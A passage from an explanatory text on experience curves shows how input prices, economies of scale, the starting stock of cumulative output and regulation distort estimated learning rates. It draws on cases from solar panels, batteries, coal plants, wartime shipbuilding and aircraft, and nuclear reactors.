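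Some improvements can't be measured in a simple unit. McNerney and colleagues cite the Model T Ford, whose cost followed Wright's law closely from 1909 until Ford stopped making it. Ford's later cars performed better and cost more, so a single curve that included them would seem to show experience raising costs. The simplest correction is to end the series when the product changes. Another is a hedonic regression, which estimates how much buyers pay for each characteristic, such as engine power, and then tracks the price of a car with fixed characteristics. Neither correction works well for changes that buyers don't pay for voluntarily, as when coal plants had to add pollution controls.

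An average price can also fall because the mix of products or producers changes. Chinese companies made 32% of the panels in Pillai's data in 2005 and 82% in 2012, and their costs were about 22% lower than those of other companies with comparable technology. That shift would lower the average cost by about 12% even if no company improved. In batteries, part of the fall in the average price comes from buyers switching to lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells, which are cheaper than nickel-based ones. Those buyers save money, but the switch does not show that either kind became cheaper to make.

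### The starting stock of cumulative output

Production data seldom go back to the first unit, so the analyst has to estimate how much the industry made before the data begin. Suppose it had made 100 units, and cost falls by exactly 20% with each doubling of cumulative output. One analyst ignores the earlier output, while another assumes it was 300 units.

| True cumulative output | Unit cost | Count assuming no earlier output | Learning rate since previous row | Count assuming 300 earlier units | Learning rate since previous row |
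| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | | 400 | |
| 400 | 80 | 300 | 13% | 600 | 32% |
| 800 | 64 | 700 | 17% | 1,000 | 26% |
| 1,600 | 51 | 1,500 | 18% | 1,800 | 23% |

Ignoring output from before the series starts makes learning seem to speed up, while assuming too much of it makes learning seem to slow down. Both estimates of the learning rate approach the true 20% as new production outgrows that earlier output, so the error is largest for short series and slow-growing products.

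Nordhaus, and Lafond and colleagues, estimate the starting stock of past output by dividing the first year's output by its growth rate. The result is sensitive to that rate. First-year output of 20 units implies a starting stock of 200 at 10% growth but only 100 at 20%. An analyst can check how much this matters by re-estimating the learning rate with half and then twice the starting stock. If the learning rate changes a lot, it probably depends too heavily on the first few years of data.

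### Holding input prices constant

Let a₁, a₂ and so on be the quantities of each input in one unit of the product, and w₁, w₂ and so on their prices. Unit cost is the sum of quantity times price:

c = a₁·w₁ + a₂·w₂ + …

Better production methods mainly reduce the quantities of inputs used, while the markets for those inputs determine their prices. To remove the effect of price changes, the analyst multiplies each year's input quantities by the prices of a single base year and fits the experience curve to the resulting costs.

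Suppose a solar panel costs 100, of which silicon is 30. Cumulative output then doubles. The panel maker uses 20% less silicon per watt and all other costs also fall 20%, but the price of silicon rises 83%.

| | Before | After, at actual prices | After, at base-year prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silicon | 30 | 44 | 24 |
| All other costs | 70 | 56 | 56 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Apparent learning rate | | 0% | 20% |

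At actual prices the company seems to have learned nothing. If silicon returns to its old price during the next doubling, cost falls from 100 to 64, and the apparent learning rate jumps to 36%. Over the two doublings, the uncorrected data give the correct rate of 20% per doubling because the price of silicon is the same at the beginning and the end. Changes in input prices therefore distort the estimated learning rate most in short series and in those that begin or end during a price spike.

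The choice of base year matters when some inputs shrink faster than others. If silicon use had fallen 40% and other costs 10%, total cost would be 19% lower at the old silicon price and 23% lower at the new, higher one, because the saving in silicon counts for more when silicon is expensive. Companies also use less of an input when its price rises. Average silicon use in Pillai's data fell from 9.1 grams per watt in 2006 to 5.2 in 2012, and all of that fall counts as progress in constant-price data, although some of it was probably a response to high prices.

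Analysts often lack records of the quantities. They can instead add the input's price to the regression:

c = c0 · Y^(−b) · w^s

Here s is the percentage change in cost when the input's price changes by 1%, and it should be close to the input's share of total cost. Helveston, He and Davidson (2022) use a model of this kind that includes installed capacity and the prices of input materials in *Quantifying the cost savings of global solar photovoltaic supply chains*.

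### The silicon shortage

Solar manufacturers need polysilicon, a very pure form of silicon that the electronics industry also uses. Gambhir, Gross and Green (2014), in *The impact of policy on technology innovation and cost reduction*, report that solar makers increased their consumption from about 4,000 tonnes in 2000 to 30,000 tonnes in 2007. Supply did not keep up, and the price of polysilicon rose to a peak around 2008. In Pillai's data, a watt needed 7 grams of silicon in 2008, so each $100 increase in the price per kilogram added $0.70 to the cost per watt, a fifth of the average unit cost.

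The shortage made learning look much slower. Module prices from 1976 to 2006 give a learning rate of about 21%, but those from 1997 to 2006 give only about 12%. Reichelstein and Sahoo found that prices in 2008 and 2009 were still distinctly above the level implied by a 20% learning rate.

Yu, van Sark and Alsema (2011), in *Unraveling the photovoltaic technology learning curve*, conclude that learning continued while market prices stood still. They added input prices and plant size to the usual learning-curve equation and estimated it on data from 1976 to 2006. According to Gambhir and colleagues, who tabulate the results, the learning rate was 13.5%, and a 1% rise in the silicon price raised the module price by 0.285%. Doubling plant size lowered the module price by about 4%. From 1998 to 2006, learning and larger plants lowered module prices, but rising silicon prices offset much of the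 reduction.

Over the whole period, the same correction lowers the estimated learning rate from about 21% to 13.5%. Part of the difference comes from including plant size. The price of silicon also fell, from about $300 per kilogram in the late 1970s to $40 in the early 2000s, and a regression on cumulative output alone includes the effect of that fall in its estimate of the panel makers' learning. Correcting for the silicon price lowers the learning rate if silicon became cheaper over the sample period and raises it if silicon became more expensive.

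The exact figure of 13.5% is uncertain. The coefficient on silver, which makers use for electrical contacts, is −0.138, which implies that modules get cheaper as silver gets more expensive. More expensive silver should raise costs, so the coefficient probably reflects something else that changed at the same time as silver prices. Gambhir and colleagues also list a study by de la Tour and others covering 1990 to 2011, which estimates a silicon coefficient of 0.385 and a learning rate of 20.1%. That study leaves out plant size and research because both are too closely correlated with cumulative output. By contrast, Pillai's regression on company data finds no significant effect of cumulative output once it includes silicon prices and several other variables.

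### Coal and the fluctuating floor

Silicon got cheaper again after the shortage. Coal has had no lasting price trend since the 1880s, according to McNerney and colleagues, who add up the cost of American coal-fired electricity from its fuel, capital and maintenance. They calculate the fuel part as

fuel cost per kWh = (coal price + transport price) / (energy content of coal × plant efficiency)

The earliest plants turned less than 3% of coal's energy into electricity. The average plant reached 32–34% around 1960 and has stayed there. Rising efficiency accounted for 55% of the 90% fall in total cost between 1902 and 1970. A slight rise in the price of coal offset about 2% of the fall, so holding that price constant would barely change the long-run cost curve.

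Correcting for fuel prices would change an experience curve fitted to a short period. Between 1968 and 1978 the cost of coal-fired electricity rose 131%, and higher coal prices alone would have raised it 64%. Coal prices rose because the oil embargo that began in 1973 increased demand for coal as a substitute, and because buyers expected a miners' strike. An experience curve fitted to that decade would show strongly negative learning, although coal prices caused about half of the cost increase.

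McNerney and colleagues tested whether coal prices follow a random walk, in which each year's price is last year's plus an unpredictable change. They regressed the logarithm of each year's price on that of the year before and got a coefficient of 0.956, with an error margin of 0.053. A random walk has a coefficient of 1, and they could not reject one in any of their tests. This is weak evidence for a random walk, because such tests cannot easily distinguish one from a slow return to an average. But coal prices show no sign of the steady fall that an experience curve assumes. McNerney and colleagues suggest this is because, if traders could foresee a large fall in the price, they would sell in advance and bring it down at once.

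The fuel price sets a fluctuating floor under the cost of coal-fired electricity. Average efficiency has improved more than tenfold since the 1880s, but raising it from 33% to 43% would cut fuel cost by only 23%. If construction costs began to fall again, fuel would become a larger part of the total.

A floor of this kind flattens the experience curve. Suppose fuel costs 50 and never changes, while the other 50 falls 20% with every doubling. Total cost falls 10% in the first doubling but only 5% in the sixth, even though the learning rate for the non-fuel part is constant. A power law extrapolated from total cost will eventually predict a total below the cost of the fuel. Forecasting the two parts separately avoids this problem.

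### Wind turbines

Wind turbine prices in the United States roughly doubled between 2002 and 2008, while the industry was growing fast. Samadi points to expensive steel and copper as one possible cause. If the two metals made up 20% of a turbine's cost, a doubling of their prices would add 20% to the total, enough to hide a 17% learning rate over one doubling of output.

Metal prices probably account for only part of the rise in turbine prices. Turbines also grew over the same years, which affects the price per kilowatt, and makers with full order books can charge higher margins. An analyst needs to correct for all three, because correcting for metal prices alone would count the effects of larger turbines or higher margins as a loss of know-how.

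### Battery packs since 2021

Lithium-ion battery prices fell every year for a decade until material costs rose. In 2021 Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Lithium ion battery prices rise for first time in gigafactory era* reported that lithium carbonate in China cost 313% more than a year earlier. Several Chinese battery makers wrote to customers announcing new prices. In 2022 the average pack price rose 7% after inflation, the first rise since BloombergNEF began its survey in 2010. BloombergNEF's *Increase in battery prices could affect EV progress* (2022) names the cost of materials such as cobalt, nickel and lithium as the most important cause.

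Batteries had become more exposed to such shocks because the rest of the pack had become cheaper. As with coal plants, this left a larger share of the cost dependent on commodity markets. Cells contain most of the expensive materials in a pack. Energy-Storage.news' *Lithium battery pack prices go up for first time* reports that they made up about 83% of the cost of an electric vehicle's battery pack in 2022, compared with a traditional 70%.

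In 2025 battery metal prices rose again, but pack prices still fell 8%. BloombergNEF attributes the fall to excess factory capacity, intense competition and the shift to LFP. An analyst who corrected only for metal prices would conclude that learning was unusually fast, when part of the fall probably came from lower manufacturer margins.

The price rose again in 2026, by 5%, to $117 per kilowatt-hour. The figures in Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) differ widely by product and region:

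| | 2026 price ($ per kWh) | Change from 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All packs | 117 | +5% |
| Battery racks for stationary storage | 89 | +23% |
| Electric vehicle packs | 104 | +2% |
| China | 88 | +2% |
| Europe | 130 | −4% |
| North America | 145 | +16% |

Battery prices in North America and Europe moved 20 percentage points apart in one year. Learning cannot explain the gap, because battery makers draw on much the same worldwide experience whichever market they sell to. BloombergNEF attributes the North American rise to tariffs and the cost of moving production to the United States. European buyers had access to cheaper Chinese batteries and more competing suppliers.

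Tariffs are payments to governments, so an analyst should remove them before fitting a curve. China's 2% rise is a better starting point than the world average, but it includes a new consumption tax and smaller export tax rebates. Storage demand in China also exceeded expectations, which tightened LFP supply and raised rack prices. *CATL, EVE Energy lead Chinese manufacturers' battery storage cell price hikes* (Xiao, 2026) reported another round of increases in September.

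Evelina Stoikou, who leads BloombergNEF's research on battery supply chains, thinks such disturbances typically do not change the trend over five or ten years. She told Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, that she expects prices to keep falling, though more gradually than before. Her view is consistent with the long-run fall in prices, which in 2026 were still 92% below their 2010 level after inflation. But a learning rate fitted to the years since 2021 would depend heavily on lithium prices, tariffs and competition.

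### When the technology changes its own input prices

Holding input prices constant makes sense if those prices would have been the same without the technology's growth. This is nearly true of steel, since wind turbines use a small part of the world's supply. It is not true of silicon, because the growth of solar power helped cause the shortage, and the high price then attracted new producers who made polysilicon specifically for solar cells. Gambhir and colleagues report that by 2014 the price had fallen to around $20 per kilogram, half its level before the shortage.

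That fall is demand-driven progress, even though it happened outside the panel factories. Suppose that each doubling of solar output lowers the price of silicon by 10%. After one doubling, the panel that cost 100 has other costs of 56 and silicon costs of 21.6 instead of 24, so its total cost falls 22.4%. An analyst who holds the silicon price constant finds a fall of 20% and leaves out a saving that extra demand caused.

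The same objection applies to machinery. Pillai finds that when panel makers together buy twice as much production capacity in a year, they pay about 17% less per unit. An analyst who treats equipment prices as an outside influence also removes this saving from the estimate.

However, silicon also got cheaper for reasons other than solar demand. Chip makers paid for much of the early polysilicon industry, and Gambhir and colleagues think that publicly funded American research probably helped to lower its price in the 1970s and 1980s. It is better to treat polysilicon as a technology with its own cost history and ask how much of its improvement solar buyers caused, because neither the actual price nor a constant one gives the right answer for an input like this.

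If the technology uses only a small share of an input's supply, the analyst can hold the input's price constant with little risk. If it uses a large share, the length of the policy also matters. A short subsidy may raise the price of silicon or lithium and end before new suppliers have built their plants, while a longer one may also cause the price to fall once those plants open.

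## Separating economies of scale and investment from experience

An experience curve that uses costs instead of prices and holds input prices constant still combines savings from learning, higher output and new machinery. To separate these effects, analysts need two quantities in addition to the rate of output, Q, and cumulative output, Y.

Plant size is the output a factory's builders planned for. Capital per worker is the value of buildings and equipment divided by the number of workers or the hours they work. A factory's actual rate of output can differ widely from its plant size. During the Second World War, Boeing equipped its Seattle bomber plant to make 75 airplanes a month but made 362 a month at its peak.

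A higher rate of output spreads set-up time, tooling and supervision over more units. A larger plant also needs less material per unit of capacity. For example, a tank with twice the volume needs only about 59% more steel, because volume grows faster than surface area. More machinery per worker reduces the labour in each unit, but the machines cost money, so total cost falls by less than labour hours do.

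In a growing industry, all four quantities usually rise together, because higher sales fill existing plants and lead companies to build new ones, which tend to be larger and more automated.

### A cost equation with returns to scale

Suppose a plant combines labour, capital and materials into a single bundle of inputs, X, and produces

Q = A · e^(h·t) · Y^b · X^s

Here A is a constant, and the exponent s measures returns to scale. If s is 1, doubling all the inputs doubles output. If s is 1.25, doubling the inputs multiplies output by about 2.4. At constant input prices, a company that minimises its costs pays the same amount, w, for every bundle, so unit cost is w·X/Q. Solving the production function for X and substituting gives

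log c = constant − (h/s)·t − (b/s)·log Y + (1/s − 1)·log Q

The coefficient on t is the yearly fall in cost that would occur with output and experience held constant. The coefficient on log Y is the effect of experience at a given rate of output. The coefficient on log Q is the effect of scale. It is negative if s is above 1 and zero if s equals 1.

Increasing returns to scale also reduce the effect of learning on cost from b to b/s. If experience lets a plant produce 10% more with the same inputs but it keeps output constant, it will buy fewer inputs and lose some of its scale savings. With constant returns, the learning term is the same as in the power law of the earlier sections.

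*Rising Marginal Costs, Rising Prices?* (2025) derives a cost function from production in the same way and adds that s equals average cost divided by marginal cost when there are no fixed costs. An analyst with good accounting data can therefore estimate s without using the cost history.

Many classic studies measure labour hours per unit instead of cost. Their equation needs one more term, −(a/s)·log k, where k is capital per worker and a is the exponent on capital in the production function. Without this term, labour hours saved by machines are counted as learning.

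The equation describes a single plant. If an industry with one factory builds a second, identical one, its output doubles but neither factory gains any economies of scale. With industry data, average output per plant is therefore a better choice for Q.

### When output stops growing

If a plant has b/s and 1 − 1/s both equal to 0.2, no outside progress, and output that has always grown at a logarithmic rate of 0.20 a year, its cumulative output is five times its current annual output. Learning and scale each lower cost by about 4% a year, or about 8% together. A regression on cumulative output alone gives a slope of 0.4, or a learning rate of 24%, although experience lowers cost by only 13% per doubling of cumulative output.

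If output then levels off, the scale savings stop growing, but experience still accumulates. In the first year, cumulative output rises from five years' worth of production to six, which lowers cost by 3.6%. In the second year, it rises to seven, which lowers cost by another 3.0%.

The table compares this plant with three others whose costs also fell 7.7% a year while output grew, but for different reasons. The last column is for the case where output drops by half instead of levelling off.

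| Cause of the past decline | Level output, year 1 | Level output, year 5 | Output halves, year 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale only (exponent 0.4) | 0% | 0% | +32% |
| Scale and learning (0.2 each) | −3.6% | −2.1% | +13% |
| Learning only (exponent 0.4) | −7.0% | −4.1% | −3.7% |
| Outside progress only (h = 0.08) | −7.7% | −7.7% | −7.7% |

A single year of constant output can distinguish economies of scale from the other causes. Distinguishing learning from outside progress takes longer, because their effects on cost differ by less than a percentage point in the first year. A sharp fall in output provides more evidence for both distinctions.

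Such a fall in output can also leave a large plant running at half capacity. It then costs more per unit than a small plant running at full capacity, because the company is still paying for equipment and supervisors it no longer needs. The rise in cost after a cutback therefore overstates the advantage of a large plant over a small one. The test also assumes that output fell for some reason other than a rise in cost. The end of a war meets this condition better than an ordinary slump in sales.

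### Liberty ships

American shipyards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design, during the Second World War, and the labour needed per ship fell steeply. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping estimated a production function for the yards that included capital and cumulative output. When he added calendar time, its effect was insignificant, and he attributed the gains to production experience.

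The result depended on how well he had measured capital. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) constructed new figures for the yards' investment from records in the US National Archives. The better capital data roughly halved the estimated learning effect. Lafond and colleagues summarise the result more strongly, saying that labour productivity improved mostly because of the higher capital stock.

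An investment boom need not be extreme to produce an error of this size. Suppose that hours per ship fall 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, a slope of 0.32, and that a/s is one third. If capital per worker rises 40% over the same doubling, the added machinery accounts for 0.16 of the 0.32 slope. The learning rate is then about 10% instead of 20%.

Thompson also found evidence that the yards achieved part of the measured gain by lowering quality. Hours per ship are a poor measure of productivity if the later ships were worse.

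In 1990, Argote, Beckman and Epple also studied the Liberty data, allowing for know-how to fade over time. Mishina reports that in their estimates only 3.2% of the stock of knowledge survived after a year, a loss of about 25% a month. At that rate, a yard with steady output retains experience equivalent to only about four months of production. If output falls, the stock of know-how soon falls too, so learning with rapid forgetting looks almost the same as economies of scale. Mishina doubts that anyone forgets so quickly, and points out that labour turnover explained little of the loss.

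### The B-17 plant

Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle made almost nothing but B-17 heavy bombers, for a single customer that kept detailed records. In September 1941 it delivered five airplanes that had taken an average of 142,837 direct labour hours. By August 1944 the average was 15,316.

New machinery explains little of the decline after the first year. Mishina found that 69% of Boeing's wartime investment in the plant was in place by the end of 1941 and 96% by the end of 1942. Workers' manual skill is also an unlikely explanation. Many experienced men enlisted or became supervisors, and by early 1944 the company employed 16,000 women, most of whom had held a factory job for only a year or two. The airplane did not become simpler either, since most design changes added equipment and guns.

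Mishina attributes the gains mainly to better organisation. Boeing divided the work into more subassemblies, reduced rework and coordinated deliveries more tightly, so crews spent less time waiting. The average time an airplane spent in the plant fell from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.48 months in 1944.

Output peaked in March 1944 and then fell as Boeing began converting the plant to the larger B-29. The 100 airplanes it delivered in December 1944 took 21,357 hours each, 39% more than the August low. Cumulative output was still rising, so a curve based on it alone predicts that hours would keep falling.

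Mishina used regressions to compare cumulative output with another measure of experience, the highest monthly output the plant had reached so far. All but the first of these regressions also include capital per worker.

| Variables in the regression | Fall in hours per doubling of monthly output | Fall per doubling of cumulative output | Fall per doubling of record output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
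| Cumulative output alone | | 28% | |
| Cumulative and monthly output | 23% | 18% | |
| Record and monthly output | 18% | | 31% |
| All three | 18% | 4% (not significant) | 27% |

Adding monthly output and capital per worker to the regression lowers the learning rate from 28% to 18%. Adding record output as well removes nearly all of the remaining effect of cumulative output. Mishina concludes that people learned by solving the problems of expansion, and that they learned nothing more from repeating the same work.

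The evidence for a scale effect is stronger than the evidence that learning stopped. The estimates imply that cutting output from 362 airplanes a month to 100 would raise hours per airplane by about 44%, roughly enough to account for the increase. But the plant had built several thousand airplanes by then, so building another 20% would have lowered hours by only about 5%, even with the 18% learning rate. Mishina acknowledges that the disruption of the B-29 conversion could easily have hidden an improvement of that size. Hours also kept falling for five months after output peaked, which suggests that some improvement occurred without new output records, or that earlier improvements took time to show up in finished airplanes.

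The capital figures are weakest during the conversion, the months that matter most. Mishina did not know how much of the plant still served the B-17 then, so he reduced its capital in a straight line from April 1944 to zero in May 1945. The scale estimate is also implausibly large if it describes technology alone, because an s of about 1.4 implies that doubling both labour and capital would multiply output by 2.6. Part of the estimated effect probably reflects fuller use of buildings and equipment that Boeing already had.

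Ross Thomson, an economist who commented on Mishina's paper, accepts its account for the period after mid-1942, when productivity grew 4% a month. Before that it grew 14% a month, and he thinks new equipment, economies of scale and knowledge from other firms all contributed. Lafond and colleagues say the result from Plant No. 2 does not generalise to their wider wartime data, where hours per Ford armoured car kept falling after output dropped.

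### Chemicals and wind turbines

Most industries have no cutback as sharp as Boeing's, so analysts have to compare many products or plants. *The Learning Curve and Pricing in the Chemical Processing Industries* (Lieberman 1984) found a strong and consistent learning effect in data on 37 chemical products. Economies of scale were statistically significant but small in comparison. Price declines followed the industry's cumulative output and cumulative investment more closely than they followed calendar time.

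Chemicals are a useful test because large tanks and reactors have an obvious cost advantage, and learning still appeared to matter more than scale. However, cumulative investment is an ambiguous measure of experience, because engineers learn by building plants, but each new plant also contains the latest equipment, some of which may have come from research elsewhere. Lieberman found that the steepness of the learning curves was related to research spending and capital intensity, so his learning effect probably includes more than production experience.

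Comparisons across countries can fail to separate the effects of scale and technical knowledge, as they did for wind power. Odam and de Vries (2019), in *Innovation Modelling and Multi-Factor Learning in Wind Energy Technology*, measured scale by average turbine size in Denmark, Germany, Spain and the UK. Turbine size rose so closely with their patent-based measure of technical knowledge that they could not reliably estimate both effects. They also warn that scale savings are unlikely to continue at a constant percentage as turbines grow many times larger, so a forecast that treats these savings as learning will be too optimistic.

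Prices of individual turbines offer another way to separate the effects, because large and small models on sale in the same year differ in size but share the same industry experience. *Learning curves and changing product attributes* estimates a learning curve together with an engineering model of how cost varies with turbine size, using more than 1,500 prices between 1991 and 2003. Any error in the engineering model's assumed effect of size changes the estimate of learning.

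### Should scale savings count against learning?

Extra demand lowers costs through both scale and learning, so both count toward the benefit of a permanent subsidy. If a subsidy permanently doubled the output of the plant in the worked example, cost would fall 13% through scale. It would fall another 13% through learning once cumulative output was also twice what it would have been without the subsidy, for a total saving of 24%.

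A temporary programme has a much smaller lasting effect. Suppose the plant's output has just levelled off and a subsidy doubles it for one year. If the plant can expand and contract freely, scale savings of up to 13% last only while output is high. Afterwards cumulative output is seven years' worth of normal production instead of six, and cost is 3% lower than it would otherwise have been. Five years later the difference is less than 2%. If the subsidy helped to finance a larger plant, the scale savings could last longer, provided there was still enough demand to use its capacity.

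Demand may also have less influence on plant size than this argument assumes. *Market Growth, Economies of Scale, and Plant Size* (Lieberman, 1987) studied 22 chemical products and found that new plants got larger along a time trend unrelated to how fast the market was growing. This suggests that engineers' ability to build larger plants determined how quickly plant size increased, in which case part of the savings from scale should count as exogenous progress. Faster growth could still raise the average size of an industry's plants, because more of them would be new.

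If Mishina is right about the B-17, scale and learning cannot be fully separated even in principle. Managers learned because they had to make more airplanes in the same building, so growth in output caused both the temporary and the lasting savings. A subsidy that held output constant would then produce no further learning, whereas the ordinary learning curve predicts that costs would keep falling slowly.

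## Allowing for regulation and changes in design

Governments often tighten safety and pollution rules while an industry is growing. The rules usually add to cost while experience reduces it, so the observed slope understates what the builders learned. If the rules add cost faster than experience removes it, cost rises with each doubling of cumulative output. Writers on nuclear power call this "negative learning", although the builders may have been steadily improving.

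### How rules change the slope

The size of the bias follows from Nordhaus's formula, β = b + h/g. If new rules raise cost at a yearly rate m, they reduce non-learning progress from h to h − m:

β = b + (h − m)/g

Suppose experience lowers cost by 20% per doubling (b = 0.32), there is no other progress, and new rules add 2% a year to cost. If output grows at a rate of 0.30 a year, the slope is 0.25 and the learning rate appears to be 16%. If output grows at a rate of 0.05 a year, the slope is −0.08 and cost rises by 6% with each doubling. As with other omitted causes, the distortion is larger for slow-growing technologies, such as power plants.

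A rule that raises costs once, like a one-off change in margins, distorts the estimated learning rate less when the data cover more doublings of cumulative production. If the true learning rate is 20% and a rule adds 20% to cost during one doubling, the apparent rate is 4% for that doubling but about 18.5% over ten.

Deregulation can lower a technology's costs in a way that looks like learning. The United States deregulated its railways in stages, finishing in 1980, which helped lower the cost of carrying coal to power plants. McNerney and colleagues estimate in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* that coal-fired electricity became 1.8 cents per kilowatt-hour more expensive between 1970 and 2006. The increase would have been about 2.1 cents without cheaper transport, a saving that did not come from learning by power companies.

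### Measuring what the rules cost

The simplest correction is an indicator, a variable D that equals 1 if a plant has the required equipment and 0 if it does not:

log c = constant − b·log Y + d·D + other controls

The equipment raises cost by a factor of e^d, and b is the effect of experience among plants with the same equipment. An indicator can measure d only while some new plants have the equipment and others don't. After the Clean Air Act of 1970, some American utilities met the limits on sulphur pollution by installing scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust gas. Others switched to low-sulphur coal. Later rules required scrubbers on all new plants, after which an indicator could not separate the cost of scrubbers from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Utilities that switched coal paid for the rule through their fuel bills, which a study of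 construction cost does not include.

Scrubbers may also get cheaper as engineers gain experience with them. If the regression uses the same percentage cost for scrubbers in every year, it will attribute part of this saving to learning by the plant builders.

A second method estimates a separate cost level for each construction year. These estimates include the effects of everything that affected all plants built that year, such as rules that nobody has measured, but also any learning shared by the whole industry. The analyst can then estimate learning only by comparing firms that had different amounts of experience when they built plants in the same year.

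Gordon (1990), in *Electric Utility Generating Equipment*, used this method on new American fossil-fuel plants from 1947 to 1982, controlling for size, fuel, type of construction and region. In current dollars, equipment for plants of 1981–82 cost about 5.4 times as much per kilowatt as equipment for those of 1965–66. The official price index for such equipment rose by a factor of only about 3.5, although from 1969 that index tracked small petrol or diesel generators and no steam turbines.

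Gordon had no data on pollution controls and warns that their cost may look like a price increase in these figures. He found one possible sign of this in regional differences. In his regression, plants in the Southwest cost about 21% less than comparable plants in the Northeast before 1965 and half as much afterwards, perhaps because environmental standards differed. But the unadjusted gap in average cost widened only from 22% to 28%, so the regression result may reflect something else, such as a change in the extra cost of burning coal.

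The analyst can also find out what the required parts cost and subtract that amount. American statisticians do this for cars, counting compulsory safety and pollution equipment as an improvement in quality rather than a higher price. Gordon argues that consistency requires the same treatment for power plants. The result is the cost of a plant that meets the old rules, which is the right series for measuring what builders learned. It understates what a buyer pays, because it leaves out required equipment such as scrubbers.

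Subtracting the cost of equipment required by regulation accounts only for the hardware. The equipment can also make a plant harder to design and slower to build, and it uses some of the plant's own power. In Gordon's data, new plants from 1967–69 produced about 40 million kilowatt-hours per employee, while those from 1977–79 produced only 19 million. Part of this fall came from running the newer plants for fewer hours. Gordon had no figures showing how much of the rest was due to environmental rules.

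### Coal plants after 1970

The cost of building an American coal plant, per kilowatt of capacity, fell by about 80% between 1908 and 1970, then doubled by 1987. In *The effects of technological change, experience and environmental regulation* (1984, published as a journal article in 1985), Joskow and Rose studied more than 400 coal-burning units that began operating between 1960 and 1980. They related each unit's real cost per kilowatt to its size, regional wages, its pollution controls and the year. They also controlled for the experience of the industry and the utility, for indoor or outdoor construction, and for whether the unit was the first on its site, because the first unit's cost often includes preparing the site. The working paper estimates learning separately for utilities and for architect-engineers, the firms that design a plant and manage its construction.

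McNerney and colleagues report that in these estimates scrubbers added about 15% to the cost of a plant and cooling towers about 6%. Together they add 22%, a little over a quarter of the doubling on a logarithmic scale. An experience curve that ignored them would be badly wrong about costs in the 1970s, but the equipment alone does not explain why costs began to rise.

Changes in unit size may also explain part of the rise in cost. Joskow and Rose found that cost per kilowatt falls by about 12% when a unit's size doubles (an exponent of −0.183). New units became smaller after 1970, and McNerney and colleagues apply the exponent to the change in average size and find that it would have raised cost by 41% between 1970 and 1989. Compounded with the 22% increase from pollution controls, this gives a 72% increase, compared with an actual increase of 106%.

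That arithmetic is not very reliable. Joskow and Rose got exponents between −0.454 and +0.199 when they separated units by steam pressure, and at the upper end of that range smaller units would be cheaper per kilowatt. The same calculation predicts that larger units would have cut cost by 39% from 1989 to 2006, but cost rose 45%. Joskow and Rose also found a large cost increase that none of their controls explained. The rules may have caused some of it indirectly by making plants more complicated, since such plants need more planning and take longer to build. Construction productivity was also falling at the time, and no one has established how much each cause contributed.

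### Nuclear power in the United States

Studies of reactors usually compare overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built instantly, with no interest to pay. How much this rose in the United States depends on which reactors are compared. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) puts the last of 104 reactors at seven times the cost of the first. *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) gets a factor of 14 by comparing the extremes, €600 per kilowatt for Turkey Point 3 in 1972 and €8,500 for Shoreham in 1989.

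Most early statistical studies used a time trend to represent safety regulation, and its estimated effect on cost was always positive. A time trend captures everything that changed over time, so it can't isolate the effect of regulation. A 2012 study by Cooper, which Escobar Rangel and Lévêque review, instead used the number of safety rules the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted and the fines it imposed, and found that these were the most consistent predictors of rising cost. These measures are better evidence, although counting rules gives a trivial rule the same weight as an expensive one.

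The American studies found learning mainly where the utility managed its own construction. Cantor and Hewlett suggested that experienced outside contractors had enough market power to keep the savings. McCabe blamed contracts that paid the builder's costs plus a fee, which gave the builder little reason to economise. In either case, the utility's costs would show less learning than had taken place, for reasons unrelated to safety rules.

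*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) used engineering cost accounts instead of a regression, and attributed more than half of the increase in American reactor construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising labour. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase. Labour productivity at recent plants was up to 13 times lower than the industry had expected. These findings weaken the claim that safety rules alone made American reactors expensive, but they don't fully separate the effect of rules from that of poor site management, because extra inspections and paperwork also need supervisors and slow the work down.

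### Nuclear power in France

France built 58 reactors between 1971 and 1999, all for the state-owned utility Électricité de France (EDF). Regulation was stable, and EDF ordered reactors in large batches of the same design. When engineers proposed an improvement, EDF's head, Marcel Boiteux, told them to save it for the next series. Under these conditions, experience should have lowered the cost of reactors if it does so anywhere.

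The best-known study, Grubler's *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (2009), found the opposite. It was the basis of his 2010 article *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*. Grubler had no costs for individual reactors, so he inferred them from EDF's total construction spending in each year. He assumed that spending on a reactor rises to a peak and then declines, and used construction dates to work out how much capacity each year's spending paid for.

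| Period | Estimated cost (1998 francs per kilowatt) |
| --- | --- |
| 1974 | 4,200 |
| 1984 | 7,000 |
| 1990 | 10,000 |
| Last four reactors, mid-1990s | 14,500 |

The final cost figure is about 3.5 times the first, with a range of 3 to 4.2 times across 24 combinations of data and assumptions. Cumulative capacity doubled about three and a half times between the end of the first series and the end of the programme, so cost rose by roughly 40% per doubling.

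Grubler thinks safety improvements contributed little to the rising cost of French reactors. He attributes the rise mainly to the moves to larger reactors and French components, a deliberate slowing of construction after 1981, and a new all-French design, the N4, for the last four units. He argues that safety was never a main reason for the changes in design. This is limited evidence that safety added little to costs, because a redesign done for other reasons can still include expensive safety features, and he did not estimate what those features cost.

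In 2012 the French national audit office published the actual costs of the country's reactors. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque compared them with Grubler's estimates, which were accurate for the early reactors but too high for the later ones. Cost rose 3.76% a year in the official figures and 8.97% a year in Grubler's. In the data of Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, cost per kilowatt still more than doubled, from €920 for two reactors completed in 1980 to €2,200 for two completed in 2000.

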